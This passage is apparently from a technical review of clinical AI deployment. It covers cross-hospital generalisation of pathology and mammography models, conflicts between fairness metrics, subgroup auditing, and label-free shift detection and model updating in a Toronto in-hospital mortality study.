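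Hua and Zhou then trained ResNet-18 networks on a cleaned version of the collection and tested them on 150 patients from other institutions. Models trained with two methods reached AUROCs of about 0.95 on photographs held out from the original collection, but 0.58 and 0.50 on the new patients, and they classified most of the normal images as cancer. Hua and Zhou mainly blame the higher magnification of the new images, though the staining, cameras and patients also differed.

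Tissue Concepts might do better than these small networks, but pretraining on pathology images doesn't guarantee that. Hua and Zhou trained a linear probe on Phikon's embeddings at one magnification and tested it at another. Its AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.672 for a similar-sized network pretrained on everyday photographs. To find out whether its model works elsewhere, a hospital would need slides from another laboratory, including both cancers and benign tissue.

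## Unequal errors across patient groups after fine-tuning

A model that works well on average at a new hospital can still miss disease more often in some patient groups than in others, and an overall AUROC won't reveal this. Whether the gap counts as unfair depends on which errors the hospital compares, and the usual fairness measures can give conflicting results.

### Why fairness measures conflict

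Equalised odds requires a model to have the same true positive rate (sensitivity) and the same false positive rate in every group. Calibration within groups requires predicted risks to match observed rates in every group, so that, for example, 20% of the patients given a predicted risk of 20% have the condition. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the model labels healthy. For a pneumonia model, this is the share of pneumonia cases it misses. Many chest X-ray models also predict "no finding", and for that label the underdiagnosis rate is the false positive rate, because a false positive is an ill patient labelled healthy.

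Suppose a disease affects 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and a hospital tests 900 patients from each. A model gives every patient a risk of either 50% or 5%. In both groups, 50% of the patients given the higher risk have the disease, as do 5% of those given the lower risk. The hospital flags the patients given a 50% risk. The table compares this model with one that has equal error rates in the two groups.

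| | Calibrated: A | Calibrated: B | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 180 | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Patients flagged | 300 | 100 | 300 | 244 |
| Flagged patients with the disease | 150 | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| Share of cases missed | 17% | 44% | 17% | 17% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 21% | 6% | 21% | 21% |
| Chance that a flagged patient has the disease | 50% | 50% | 50% | 31% |

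The calibrated model misses far more of group B's cases. Equalising the errors fixes that, but a flag then means a lower risk in group B. The conflict follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of disease if flagged = odds of disease in the group × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

If the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal across groups, a flagged patient's odds of having the condition differ between groups by the same factor as the odds before the flag, here 2.25. When prevalence differs, this holds for every model except a perfect one.

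The conflict between equal error rates and calibration also appears in experiments. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many chest X-ray networks to predict "no finding". Networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85). In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested two corrections on simulated patients. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the equalised-odds gap in all 48 runs. Recalibrating each group separately improved calibration but reduced that gap in only 19 runs.

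Roy and colleagues argue that the measure used to compare groups should depend on the decision the model informs. A missed sepsis case delays antibiotics, so a sepsis alert should have similar miss rates across groups at a given alarm rate. For a mortality score that prompts conversations about limiting treatment, a false alarm may be the worse error. The choice of measure also depends on why prevalence differs between groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives unequal access to healthcare as one cause. If one group has fewer recorded cases because doctors underdiagnose its members, a model calibrated to those records will repeat the underdiagnosis.

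### Ten mammography datasets

In *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025), Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues combined nine public datasets with 3,090 scans from a hospital in Lebanon. The public data include collections from Egypt, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, countries that mammography research often leaves out. The team fitted linear probes on five frozen foundation models to classify scans as healthy, benign or malignant, and to grade breast density from A (mostly fat) to D (very dense).

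MammoCLIP, pretrained on 25,355 mammograms, was the best of the five. The table gives its average F1 score, with the standard deviation across datasets in brackets.

| Training | Diagnosis | Density |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, tested on the same one | 0.73 (0.11) | 0.53 (0.19) |
| One dataset, tested on the others | 0.32 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.08) |
| All datasets pooled | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.59 (0.17) |
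| Pooled, with DANN | 0.54 (0.14) | 0.56 (0.14) |
| Pooled, with GroupDRO | 0.57 (0.14) | 0.66 (0.08) |

Pooled training worked much better than using a probe trained elsewhere. The benefit is less clear for a hospital with its own labels, since pooled training scored higher than local training for density but lower for diagnosis. Pooled training also left large differences between datasets.

The classifiers performed worse on groups with few images. Density grades A and D made up 11% and 9% of the data, and women under 40 and over 70 about 10% each. Most of the classifiers performed especially poorly on grade A.

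GroupDRO was the mitigation that worked, though only for density. In ordinary pooled training, large datasets dominate, as the largest hospital did in NYU's shared readmission model. GroupDRO minimises

max over q of Σ q_d L_d

where L_d is the average error on dataset d and the weights q_d add up to 1. In effect, training keeps shifting weight to whichever dataset currently has the highest error. This raised the density score, more than halved the spread between datasets and improved predictions for grade A. For diagnosis it lowered the score without reducing the spread. Germani and colleagues suspect the uneven labels, such as the absence of benign scans in the Iraqi data.

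DANN instead penalises the model for features that reveal which dataset an image came from. The features held more information about the dataset than about the label, so removing the dataset information probably removed some of the label information too. Stain correction on tissue slides has the same weakness.

These results provide limited evidence about missed cancers because the paper's fairness scores are for density grading. They measure whether the model recognises a dense breast, not whether it overlooks a tumour in one. For age, the paper shows example images but no error rates. Germani and colleagues report 1,993 benign scans and two malignant ones in the Lebanese data, with both malignant scans in the training set. The test therefore can't show how many cancers any of these models would miss in Lebanon. The imbalance also makes a shortcut possible, because a probe that recognises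 images from the Lebanese hospital can rule out cancer and almost always be right.

### Adapting a model to one group

If pooled training favours the majority, a hospital could adapt a separate copy of the model for each group. Parkhimchyk (2026) tested this in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, with 490 configurations covering 19 combinations of dataset and group, a few of which used photographs of celebrities. The medical experiments used chest X-rays and retinal images from Asian, Black and White patients. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probes and three kinds of visual prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few extra inputs processed alongside the image.

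The table shows how much AUROC changed when a model adapted to one group replaced a model adapted to everyone. Each figure is an average over all the thesis's combinations of pretrained model and adaptation method, 25 for X-rays and 15 for retinal images.

| Data | Training images: Asian / Black / White | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, full set | 27,721 / 54,095 / 276,122 | −0.015 | −0.011 | +0.003 |
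| Retina, unbalanced | 601 / 1,027 / 5,372 | −0.013 | −0.012 | +0.007 |
| Chest X-rays, 1,000 per model | 1,000 each | −0.002 | +0.002 | −0.007 |
| Retina, balanced | 700 each | +0.004 | +0.013 | +0.015 |

With unbalanced data, separate adaptation slightly helped the White majority but harmed Black and Asian patients, the two groups it was meant to help. On the full X-ray set, it improved AUROC for Black patients in three of the 25 combinations and for Asian patients in two. Adapting a model only to Asian patients excludes more than 90% of the training images, and this loss evidently outweighs the benefit of a closer match.

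Parkhimchyk reports that minority groups benefited most from separate models when labels were scarce, but the 1,000-image results support this only weakly. In that comparison, the pooled model was trained on 250 images from each of four groups, while each separate model was trained on 1,000 images from one group. Although the separate models had four times as many images of the group they were trained for, average scores rose by only 0.002 for Black patients and did not rise for Asian patients. Some individual gains were much larger, such as a rise from 0.655 to 0.696 for Black patients with one prompt-tuned model, but in other cases scores fell by more than 0.02.

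The balanced retinal data provide the best evidence for separate adaptation, since most methods improved results for all three groups. But the test set had only 300 patients per group, and the typical gain was about as large as the standard error of a single score. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) provides some evidence against separate adaptation, because classifiers trained on both men and women usually did better than those trained on only one sex.

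Separate models also create a practical problem, because their scores may not be on the same scale. On the balanced retinal data, one set of separate linear probes matched or beat the pooled probe in every group, yet AUROC for all patients together fell from 0.844 to 0.796. A clinic that ranks everyone on one waiting list would have to recalibrate the models first, and would need to know each patient's race before choosing a model.

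The thesis also shows that patient groups can have similar AUROCs but unequal error rates. With pooled adaptation on the full X-ray set, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups averaged only 0.015 in AUROC, but 14 percentage points in underdiagnosis (the false positive rate for "no finding"). (These two columns appear to be swapped in the chest X-ray tables.) Lowering every Black patient's disease score by the same amount wouldn't change their AUROC, but more of those who are ill would fall below the threshold. Separate adaptation left the average underdiagnosis gap at 14 points, although it fell from 13.5 to 10.4 with E2VPT, the most elaborate form of prompt tuning.

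### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Yang and colleagues' study is the standard reference on whether fairness transfers between hospitals. It predates most work on X-ray foundation models and used DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs. The team trained 3,456 versions of it on X-rays from Boston to detect four findings, with and without bias-reduction methods. Without those methods, underdiagnosis rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Two of the methods, GroupDRO and DANN, could close such gaps on the Boston X-rays with little loss of AUROC.

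The team then tested the models on five outside datasets. A model's overall accuracy in Boston predicted its accuracy elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston often did not predict its fairness elsewhere. For five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, the fairness gap in Boston correlated negatively with the gap elsewhere, and for three others the correlation was positive but weak.

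A model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" wrongly cleared ill women and ill men there at almost the same rate. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. The gap grew because the error rate rose more for women than for men, and equalising errors at the first hospital does not prevent such unequal increases.

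Yang and colleagues found that the models with the least demographic information in their embeddings tended to stay fairest at new sites. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found no such link in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, though they used only one site. They froze Rad-DINO, an X-ray foundation model, and compared three small networks trained on top of it. The most complex network, which combined features from several layers, raised AUROC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855 and made race easier to predict, but it did not consistently widen or narrow the gaps between groups. Features from the early layers contained the least information about race but produced some of the largest gaps.

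Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps only in AUROC, which misses a uniform shift in one group's scores, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold, which can reveal such a shift. Gupta and colleagues also compared only a few adapters. Their result is a good reason to measure errors directly rather than infer them from the amount of racial information in an embedding, but it does not rule out that a model uses race as a shortcut.

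### Inherited bias and local bias

A gap in error rates between patient groups after fine-tuning can come from the pretrained model or from the hospital's sample. To separate these causes, a hospital has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) compared models on the same data. After full fine-tuning, the F1 gap between men and women was 12.6 percentage points for one version of MedCLIP and 2.5 for GLoRIA. The paper attributes the larger gaps to the models, not the dataset. This is reasonable evidence of inherited bias, though models also differ in how well they respond to a given fine-tuning recipe. GLoRIA's gaps generally shrank after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning doesn't always widen them.

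Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, did the reverse, fully fine-tuning the same models on patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or a mixture. Within each comparison, every sample had the same number of positive images and the same number of negatives (5,000 negatives for chest X-rays and 1,000 for retinal photographs). One task was to detect an enlarged heart on Spanish chest X-rays. The condition was present in 6.2% of older patients and 0.9% of younger ones. For EVA-X, a chest X-ray foundation model, the table gives average precision (similar to AUPRC) on test patients of all ages.

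| Positive training images | Under 60 only | 60 and over only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.538 |
| 500 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.654 |

Surprisingly, the mixed sample did worst of the three samples with 100 positives, but all three gave similar results by 500. DINOv3 showed the opposite trend on the same X-rays, gaining more from older patients as the number of positives grew. On retinal photographs, a mixed sample beat an older-only one at 300 positives, but not significantly at 100 or 400.

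A hospital shouldn't conclude that it can leave out an age group. The confidence intervals account for chance variation among test patients but not between training runs, and a second run with 100 positives could give a noticeably different score. The scores in the table also combine all ages, so they can hide worse performance among the patients the sample excluded. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues do show that the effect of a skewed sample depends on the model and the number of labels, so it is hard to predict without testing.

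A hospital could run a small version of both experiments. It would fit a linear probe to its own sample, then refit it after weighting the patients so that the disease is equally common in every group. If the gap shrinks, the local sample was at least partly responsible. If it persists, the hospital can try a second pretrained model on the same patients. A gap that remains after both changes may come from errors in the measurements themselves, which no choice of model or sample would correct. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which pulse oximeters missed low blood oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

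### Auditing a deployed model

After deployment, a hospital should start by checking the type of error that matters for its decision across a short list of groups chosen in advance. Age, sex, and race or ethnicity belong on most lists, and age deserves particular attention because it produced the largest gaps in Yang's study. Other groupings depend on the task, such as breast density for mammography or insurance status for a readmission model. A long list increases the risk of false alarms. With 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one spurious gap is 54%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends correcting for the number of tests and reporting statistical power alongside each gap.

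The power to detect a difference in missed cases between groups depends on the number of positives in the smaller group and hardly at all on that group's total size. The table shows how many positives the smaller group needs for an 80% chance of finding that the model detects a lower share of its cases, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The figures are based on a model that detects 85% of cases in the larger group.

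| Cases detected in the smaller group | Positives in each group, if equal in size | Positives in the smaller group, if the other is far larger | Patients to follow in that smaller group, if 1 in 11 has the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70 | 45 | 500 |
| 75% | 250 | 150 | 1,600 |
| 80% | 900 | 500 | 5,500 |

If the smaller group makes up a tenth of all patients, detecting a ten-point gap requires following about 16,000 patients. A small hospital would have to combine several years of data or share counts with other hospitals using the same model.

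Some audits accept far smaller groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) required at least 30 positives and 30 negatives, which is enough to calculate an error rate but gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way at 85% sensitivity. The study also tested whether audit verdicts changed when the computer carried out the model's arithmetic differently. Of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. An audit should therefore be able to return "undetermined" as well as "pass" and "fail". *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that even a very large gap may be inconclusive when a group has only a few patients.

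Recorded outcomes can make a model look more sensitive than it is. If doctors investigate mainly the patients whom the model flags, many missed cases never enter the records. More of these misses stay hidden in groups with less access to follow-up care. Checking a random sample of unflagged patients from each group would correct for this, at some expense.

When the records lack race or ethnicity, the hospital can still audit by age, sex and any other recorded characteristic. It can also ask patients for their race or ethnicity. To compare missed cases, it needs answers only from people who turned out to have the disease, so finding 150 positives in a group that makes up a tenth of cases means asking about 1,500 people instead of 16,000. Comparing false alarms would also require a sample of healthy patients. A model can predict race from the images, but its errors would obscure real gaps between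 groups, and patients may not have agreed to it.

A hospital can also look for poorly served patients without naming the groups first. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) sorted medical images into subgroups using embeddings from a separate model, compared accuracy between subgroups, and then checked which recorded characteristics the patients in each subgroup shared. Embeddings from CLIP, which was trained on everyday images, revealed gaps about as large as those from its medical counterpart, BiomedCLIP, but in different patients. With BiomedCLIP, the search linked 4 of 15 subgroups to lung disease and picked out older patients. With CLIP, it found links to body mass index but none to lung disease. Such a search can miss a racial gap if the embeddings group patients by something else, such as the scanner. It also compares many subgroups at once,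 so the hospital should confirm any gap on new patients before acting on it.

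## Seven Toronto hospitals: detecting shift before outcomes are known

An audit of missed cases needs many patients with known outcomes, but some changes appear sooner in the model's predictions. If a model starts predicting a high risk of death for far more patients, the hospital can notice that something has changed before it knows who died.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested this idea on the records of 143,049 adults admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within the next 14 days. It makes its first prediction 24 hours after admission and a new one daily, using 91 inputs such as lab results, transfusions and imaging reports. The team trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated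 its deployment on data from 2019 and 2020.

The model is a small recurrent network trained on labelled outcomes, not a foundation model. The monitoring method would work the same way on a fine-tuned foundation model because it uses only the predicted risks. The results on updating the model apply less well to a foundation model, since a network with two layers of 128 units may forget at a different rate from one with hundreds of millions of weights.

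For this outcome, monitoring without labels saves only about two weeks, plus any delay in recording deaths. It saves much more time when the outcome is a cancer diagnosis within a year. It also has a statistical advantage, because every patient has a predicted risk but few die. About 37 of the study's patients arrived each day across the seven hospitals, or roughly 510 in two weeks. If 5% of them died, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.85 would be about 0.05, so two weeks of data could not reveal a moderate decline.

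### From predicted risks to an alarm

The detector first reduces each patient's record to the model's output. This step comes from black box shift estimation, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced with the example of a pneumonia model. In the months after its release in August, the model labels about 0.1% of X-rays as pneumonia. In January the same model labels 5% of them, so the patients must have changed.

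Under label shift, ill and healthy patients look the same as before, so the model flags the same share of each group. If ŷ is the model's prediction, p the old distribution and q the new one,

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who die and 10% of those who survive. When 5% of patients die, it flags 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5% of them. If it starts flagging 17%, solving the equation gives a new death rate of 10%. The hospital needs no new outcomes for this calculation, only the model's error rates on old data.

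Subasri and colleagues used the predictions to detect a shift, not to estimate the new death rate. That was sensible, because the estimate is wrong if the shift is of another kind. A change in laboratory equipment, for example, could also raise the share of flagged patients from 13.5% to 17%. The method can't detect a shift that leaves the predicted risks unchanged, such as pure concept shift.

The second step measures how far the new risks differ from the old ones. The team used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed for comparing any two samples. For m old risks x and n new risks z, its square is estimated by

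MMD² = Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / (m(m − 1)) + Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) / (mn)

where the first two sums leave out pairs with i = j. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/σ), which is 1 for identical risks and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula therefore adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero.

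For example, if two old patients have risks of 0.1 and 0.2, two new patients have risks of 0.4 and 0.5, and σ = 0.05, the similarity within each pair is 0.82 and the average similarity between old and new patients is 0.21. MMD² is then 1.23.

A permutation test then determines whether that value is surprisingly large. The program pools the patients, randomly relabels them as "old" or "new", and recalculates MMD² many times. The p-value, in the form given by *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), is

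p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

so a p-value below 0.01 requires at least 100 shuffles. In the four-patient example, there are only six ways to assign the labels, and two of them give 1.23. The exact p-value is therefore 0.33, even though the two groups look completely different. With so few patients, no result could be significant.

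The test keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size if the patients are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information (*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, 2024). Hospital patients only roughly meet this condition, because several may arrive in the same flu outbreak and one patient may contribute several predictions.

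To monitor the model over time, Subasri and colleagues repeated the test every day on the most recent 14 days of data. They chose 14 days partly because the average stay was just under two weeks. They had decided to combine model outputs with MMD after trying several alternatives on data they had altered by adding noise or swapping features.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) also found that model outputs were the best summary overall for detecting shift, in tests on handwritten digits and small photographs. However, when applied to those outputs with 1,000 images, separate tests on each class probability detected 70% of shifts, while MMD detected 50%. A mortality model gives one risk per patient, so a hospital could easily try both kinds of test on its own data.

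### What the detector caught in Toronto

The table lists the changes that Subasri and colleagues examined.

| Change | Shift detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger groups |
| Men or women | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care institutions | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals, used at academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals, used at community ones | No |
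| Change in the number of BNP tests, one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests, same hospital | Yes |
| High-sensitivity troponin test introduced, two hospitals | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020 | Yes |

The result for hospital type differs by direction because each direction uses a different model. The model trained at the source hospitals predicts the risks for both samples. MMD itself gives the same value whichever sample comes first. The academic hospitals also supplied 2.35 times as many admissions, and their model may have learned from a wider range of patients.

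Moving the community model to academic hospitals lowered AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 while AUPRC fell by 0.26. AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is, so part of that fall may be due to a lower death rate among younger patients at academic hospitals.

The pandemic result shows why a short window is useful. Average predicted risks over the whole pandemic period were not detectably different from those before it, but monitoring with a 14-day window detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

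The troponin result is harder to judge. Troponin is a marker of heart damage, and two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test in February 2015. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such a switch as an example of covariate shift, because the new results aren't comparable with the old ones. If the mortality model gave troponin little weight, the detector correctly raised no alarm. But if the predicted risks became too high for some heart patients and too low for others, their overall distribution could have stayed the same while the predictions got worse. Subasri and colleagues report performance losses only for the shifts they detected, so either explanation is possible.

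BNP is a marker of heart failure and D-dimer of blood clots. One alarm came in 2015 and the other in 2018, though the paper is inconsistent about which test changed in which year. The losses in some patient groups were large.

| Shift | Patients' diagnosis | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNP | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| BNP | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 | −0.19 |
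| D-dimer | Digestive diseases | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer | Cancer | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| D-dimer | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Both | Respiratory diseases | −0.12 | −0.26 |

The losses are probably less certain than these numbers suggest. The study's standard deviations, mostly 0.02 to 0.06 for AUROC, come from training the network five times with different random starts. They don't include the variation due to which patients happened to be in each group, and some groups were small. In the D-dimer comparison, there were 8.78 admissions before the change for each one after it. For cancer patients the ratio was exactly 30 to 1, which suggests that very few of the patients admitted after the change had cancer.

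Those ratios also imply that the share of patients with cancer fell by about 70%, so the mix of patients or the way the hospital coded diagnoses must have changed along with the number of D-dimer tests. The alarm correctly detected a change, but the hospital couldn't safely conclude that D-dimer testing was the cause, or that returning to the old testing pattern would restore the model's accuracy.

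### A coding change in Boston

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. They trained separate models for each year to predict death in hospital and tested each one on every other year. The models were random forests and gradient-boosted trees, not foundation models, and their inputs were patient characteristics and broad groups of diagnosis and procedure codes.

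Separately, the team measured how much the distribution of patient data differed between each pair of years. When they plotted the years as points, with similar years close together, the points formed two clusters, one from before and one from after American hospitals switched from the ICD-9 coding system, with about 13,000 codes, to ICD-10, with about 68,000. The models also performed best on years from the same coding period as their training data. Death rates stayed stable, so label shift doesn't explain the pattern.

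The agreement between the two groupings was statistically significant in 23 of 24 comparisons, most with P values of 0.02 or 0.03. But each comparison has only 12 data points, one per year. If one method divides the 12 years after the sixth and the other after the seventh, Fisher's exact test gives P = 0.015, whatever caused either division. The test treats the years as independent, although neighbouring years usually resemble each other. MIMIC-IV obscures admission dates to protect privacy, so a patient's assigned year may be off by one. However, the main conclusions held when the team used three-year periods instead.

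The study is reasonable evidence that a model can perform worse when its inputs shift substantially. It is weaker evidence that an alarm is useful, because the hospital knew about the coding switch in advance and could have scheduled a check of its models. The switch would matter even more for a medical-records foundation model with a fixed vocabulary.

### Fine-tuning by hospital type

A shift between hospitals is present from the first day, so Subasri and colleagues also tested ways of adapting the Toronto model before deployment. Their "pretraining" is ordinary training with labels at other hospitals, not the label-free kind used for foundation models. To fine-tune the model for a new hospital, they trained only its final layer for 1 or 10 passes through the data, which is close to fitting a linear probe.

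Training on all seven hospitals improved AUROC by 0.04 on average at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals improved it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the extra 0.01 means little given standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04. Specialising had a clearer effect at academic hospitals, where a model's performance declined steadily as the team fine-tuned it on more community data.

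Fine-tuning on hospitals of the same type helped at six of the seven sites. The exception was Hospital 2, where the best model was trained without Hospital 3's data. The two hospitals differed most in their share of patients admitted for "factors influencing health status", with a gap of 17 percentage points. Most of these patients were receiving palliative care, and the model ranked them less accurately than any other group, with an AUROC of 0.75. A hospital that uses data from others should therefore compare reasons for admission as well as hospital type.

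The detector found no shift when the academic model was used at community hospitals, yet fine-tuning improved results there. The absence of an alarm therefore did not reliably indicate whether adaptation would help.

### Updating the model after an alarm

During the simulated deployment, from March 2019 to August 2020, the team used alarms to trigger updates. After each one, the model resumed training on recent patients. The best version used these settings:

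| Setting | Best value |
|---|---|
| Time between updates | 120 days |
| Data used for each update | Previous 60 days |
| p-value needed for an alarm | 0.01 |
| Encounters in each test | 1,000 |

Training for longer at each update made the model overfit the recent patients and forget what it had learned from earlier ones. Updating the model on every recent encounter worked better than using only those where it had predicted the outcome correctly or had predicted death.

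Subasri and colleagues report that triggered updates worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The comparison is flawed because the fixed intervals they describe ranged from 7 to 60 days, while the best triggered version waited 120 days, and a model that is updated less often has fewer chances to forget. A fixed 120-day schedule might have done just as well, in which case the alarms would have contributed nothing. The team also appears to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months it used to measure the benefit, which tends to exaggerate the benefit of the chosen version.

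Updating the model requires patient outcomes, even though the alarm does not. A hospital with 10 admissions a day has about 600 patients from the previous 60 days, and only 30 deaths if 5% died. The hospital also has to rebuild the detector after each update, because the new model may give different risks to the same patients and set off another alarm.

A useful model also changes the data it later learns from, a problem the simulation leaves out because no clinician acted on the Toronto predictions. If a warning leads to treatment that saves a patient, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived, and retraining teaches the model that such patients are at low risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a separate simulation study in which a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome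 whom it correctly leaves unflagged) after a single retraining.

In the Toronto study, triggered updating reportedly improved AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 over a locked model, whose weights stay fixed after release. That number is almost certainly wrong as an ordinary gain in AUROC. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. If the updated model scored a realistic 0.86, the locked one scored 0.42, meaning it tended to assign lower risk to patients who died than to those who survived.

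Nothing else in the paper suggests such a collapse. On test data from 2019 and 2020, the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnosis groups for which the text gives results, and the detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole. The reported gain may have a misplaced decimal point, since a gain of 0.04 would fit the other results. The paper gives no absolute AUROC for either model in this comparison, and the reported P value of 0.007 suggests a difference but not its size. Until someone publishes both models' scores, the finding is best read as an improvement of unknown size.

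### The cost of testing every day

A test with a threshold of 0.01 gives a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs it daily would get about 3.7 false alarms a year on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of a year without one would be less than 3%.

The daily tests aren't independent, because two consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days of patients. The expected number of days with a false alarm is still 3.7, but those days tend to come in runs, so staff might have to investigate only one or two episodes. Overlap also means that an alarm lasting several days is not much stronger evidence of a shift than one lasting a single day.

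Small hospitals also have trouble collecting enough patients. One with 10 admissions a day would need 100 days to reach the 1,000 encounters used in the best Toronto setting. The seven Toronto hospitals together had only about 510 of the study's patients in an average 14-day window. To reach 1,000, the team presumably counted repeat admissions, used several days from the same stay, or drew some patients more than once. Any of these would make the encounters less independent.

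The table shows what different schedules could detect for the earlier example model, which flags 80% of patients who die and 10% of those who survive. The last column gives the death rate at which a single test of the share of patients flagged has an 80% chance of raising an alarm, assuming that 5% of patients normally die and the reference sample is very large.

| Admissions a day | Window | Test frequency | Patients per test | False alarms per year | Detectable death rate |
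|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 14 days | Daily | 510 | 3.7 | 13% |
| 10 | 14 days | Daily | 140 | 3.7 | 20% |
| 10 | 14 days | Every 14 days | 140 | 0.26 | 20% |
| 10 | 100 days | Every 100 days | 1,000 | 0.04 | 10% |

With a 14-day window, the smaller hospital would usually notice a change only if its death rate quadrupled. With a 100-day window, it could detect a doubling, but the change might have begun more than three months earlier. A test that uses the full range of predicted risks could do somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern, although they used images and a looser threshold of 0.05. Their best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones with 100 examples, and 96% and 40% with 1,000.

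Seasonal changes trigger alarms that detect a real difference but aren't useful. If the reference sample covers the whole year, data from two weeks in January will differ from it every winter. Comparing January with earlier Januaries would avoid this but leave less data for the comparison.

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should use formal tests with known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose two separate tests. The first asks whether the data have changed, as the Toronto detector does. The second asks whether performance M has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that the hospital has set in advance:

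H₀: M(before) − M(after) ≤ τ

A hospital would run the second test only after the first had raised an alarm. This would help in Toronto's system, where a false alarm can cause an unnecessary update, with some risk that the model forgets what it learned earlier. Dolin and colleagues similarly object that models that learn continually can adapt to random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell which version of a model made a particular prediction. But the second test needs outcomes, so the hospital has to wait for them or pay someone to label a sample of patients.

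The more things a hospital monitors, the more false alarms it gets. Ten daily monitors, perhaps one per patient group, would produce about 37 false alarms a year at a threshold of 0.01. To limit the total to one a year, the hospital would need to lower each monitor's threshold to about 0.00027 and run at least 3,650 shuffles per test, and it would miss more real shifts. Dolin and colleagues instead recommend controlling the share of alarms that are false, which is usually less strict.

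Their guarantees still assume that patients within each window are independent, and they leave dependence over time to future work. Rabanser and colleagues listed correlation between neighbouring time points as an open problem in 2018. A hospital can measure its own false-alarm rate by running the detector on a past year in which the model worked well and nothing important is known to have changed. If the detector raises an alarm on far more than 1% of those days, the nominal threshold is too loose for that hospital's data.

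## Chest X-ray monitors: when an alarm means harm

The Toronto detector could show that a model's predictions had changed, but a hospital mainly needs to know whether they have become less accurate. Guan and colleagues note that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance, and that false alarms can lead staff to switch a system off. Chest X-rays are a good test of whether alarms coincide with drops in accuracy, because hospitals take many of them and radiologists' reports later supply labels.

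### X-rays through the first wave of COVID-19

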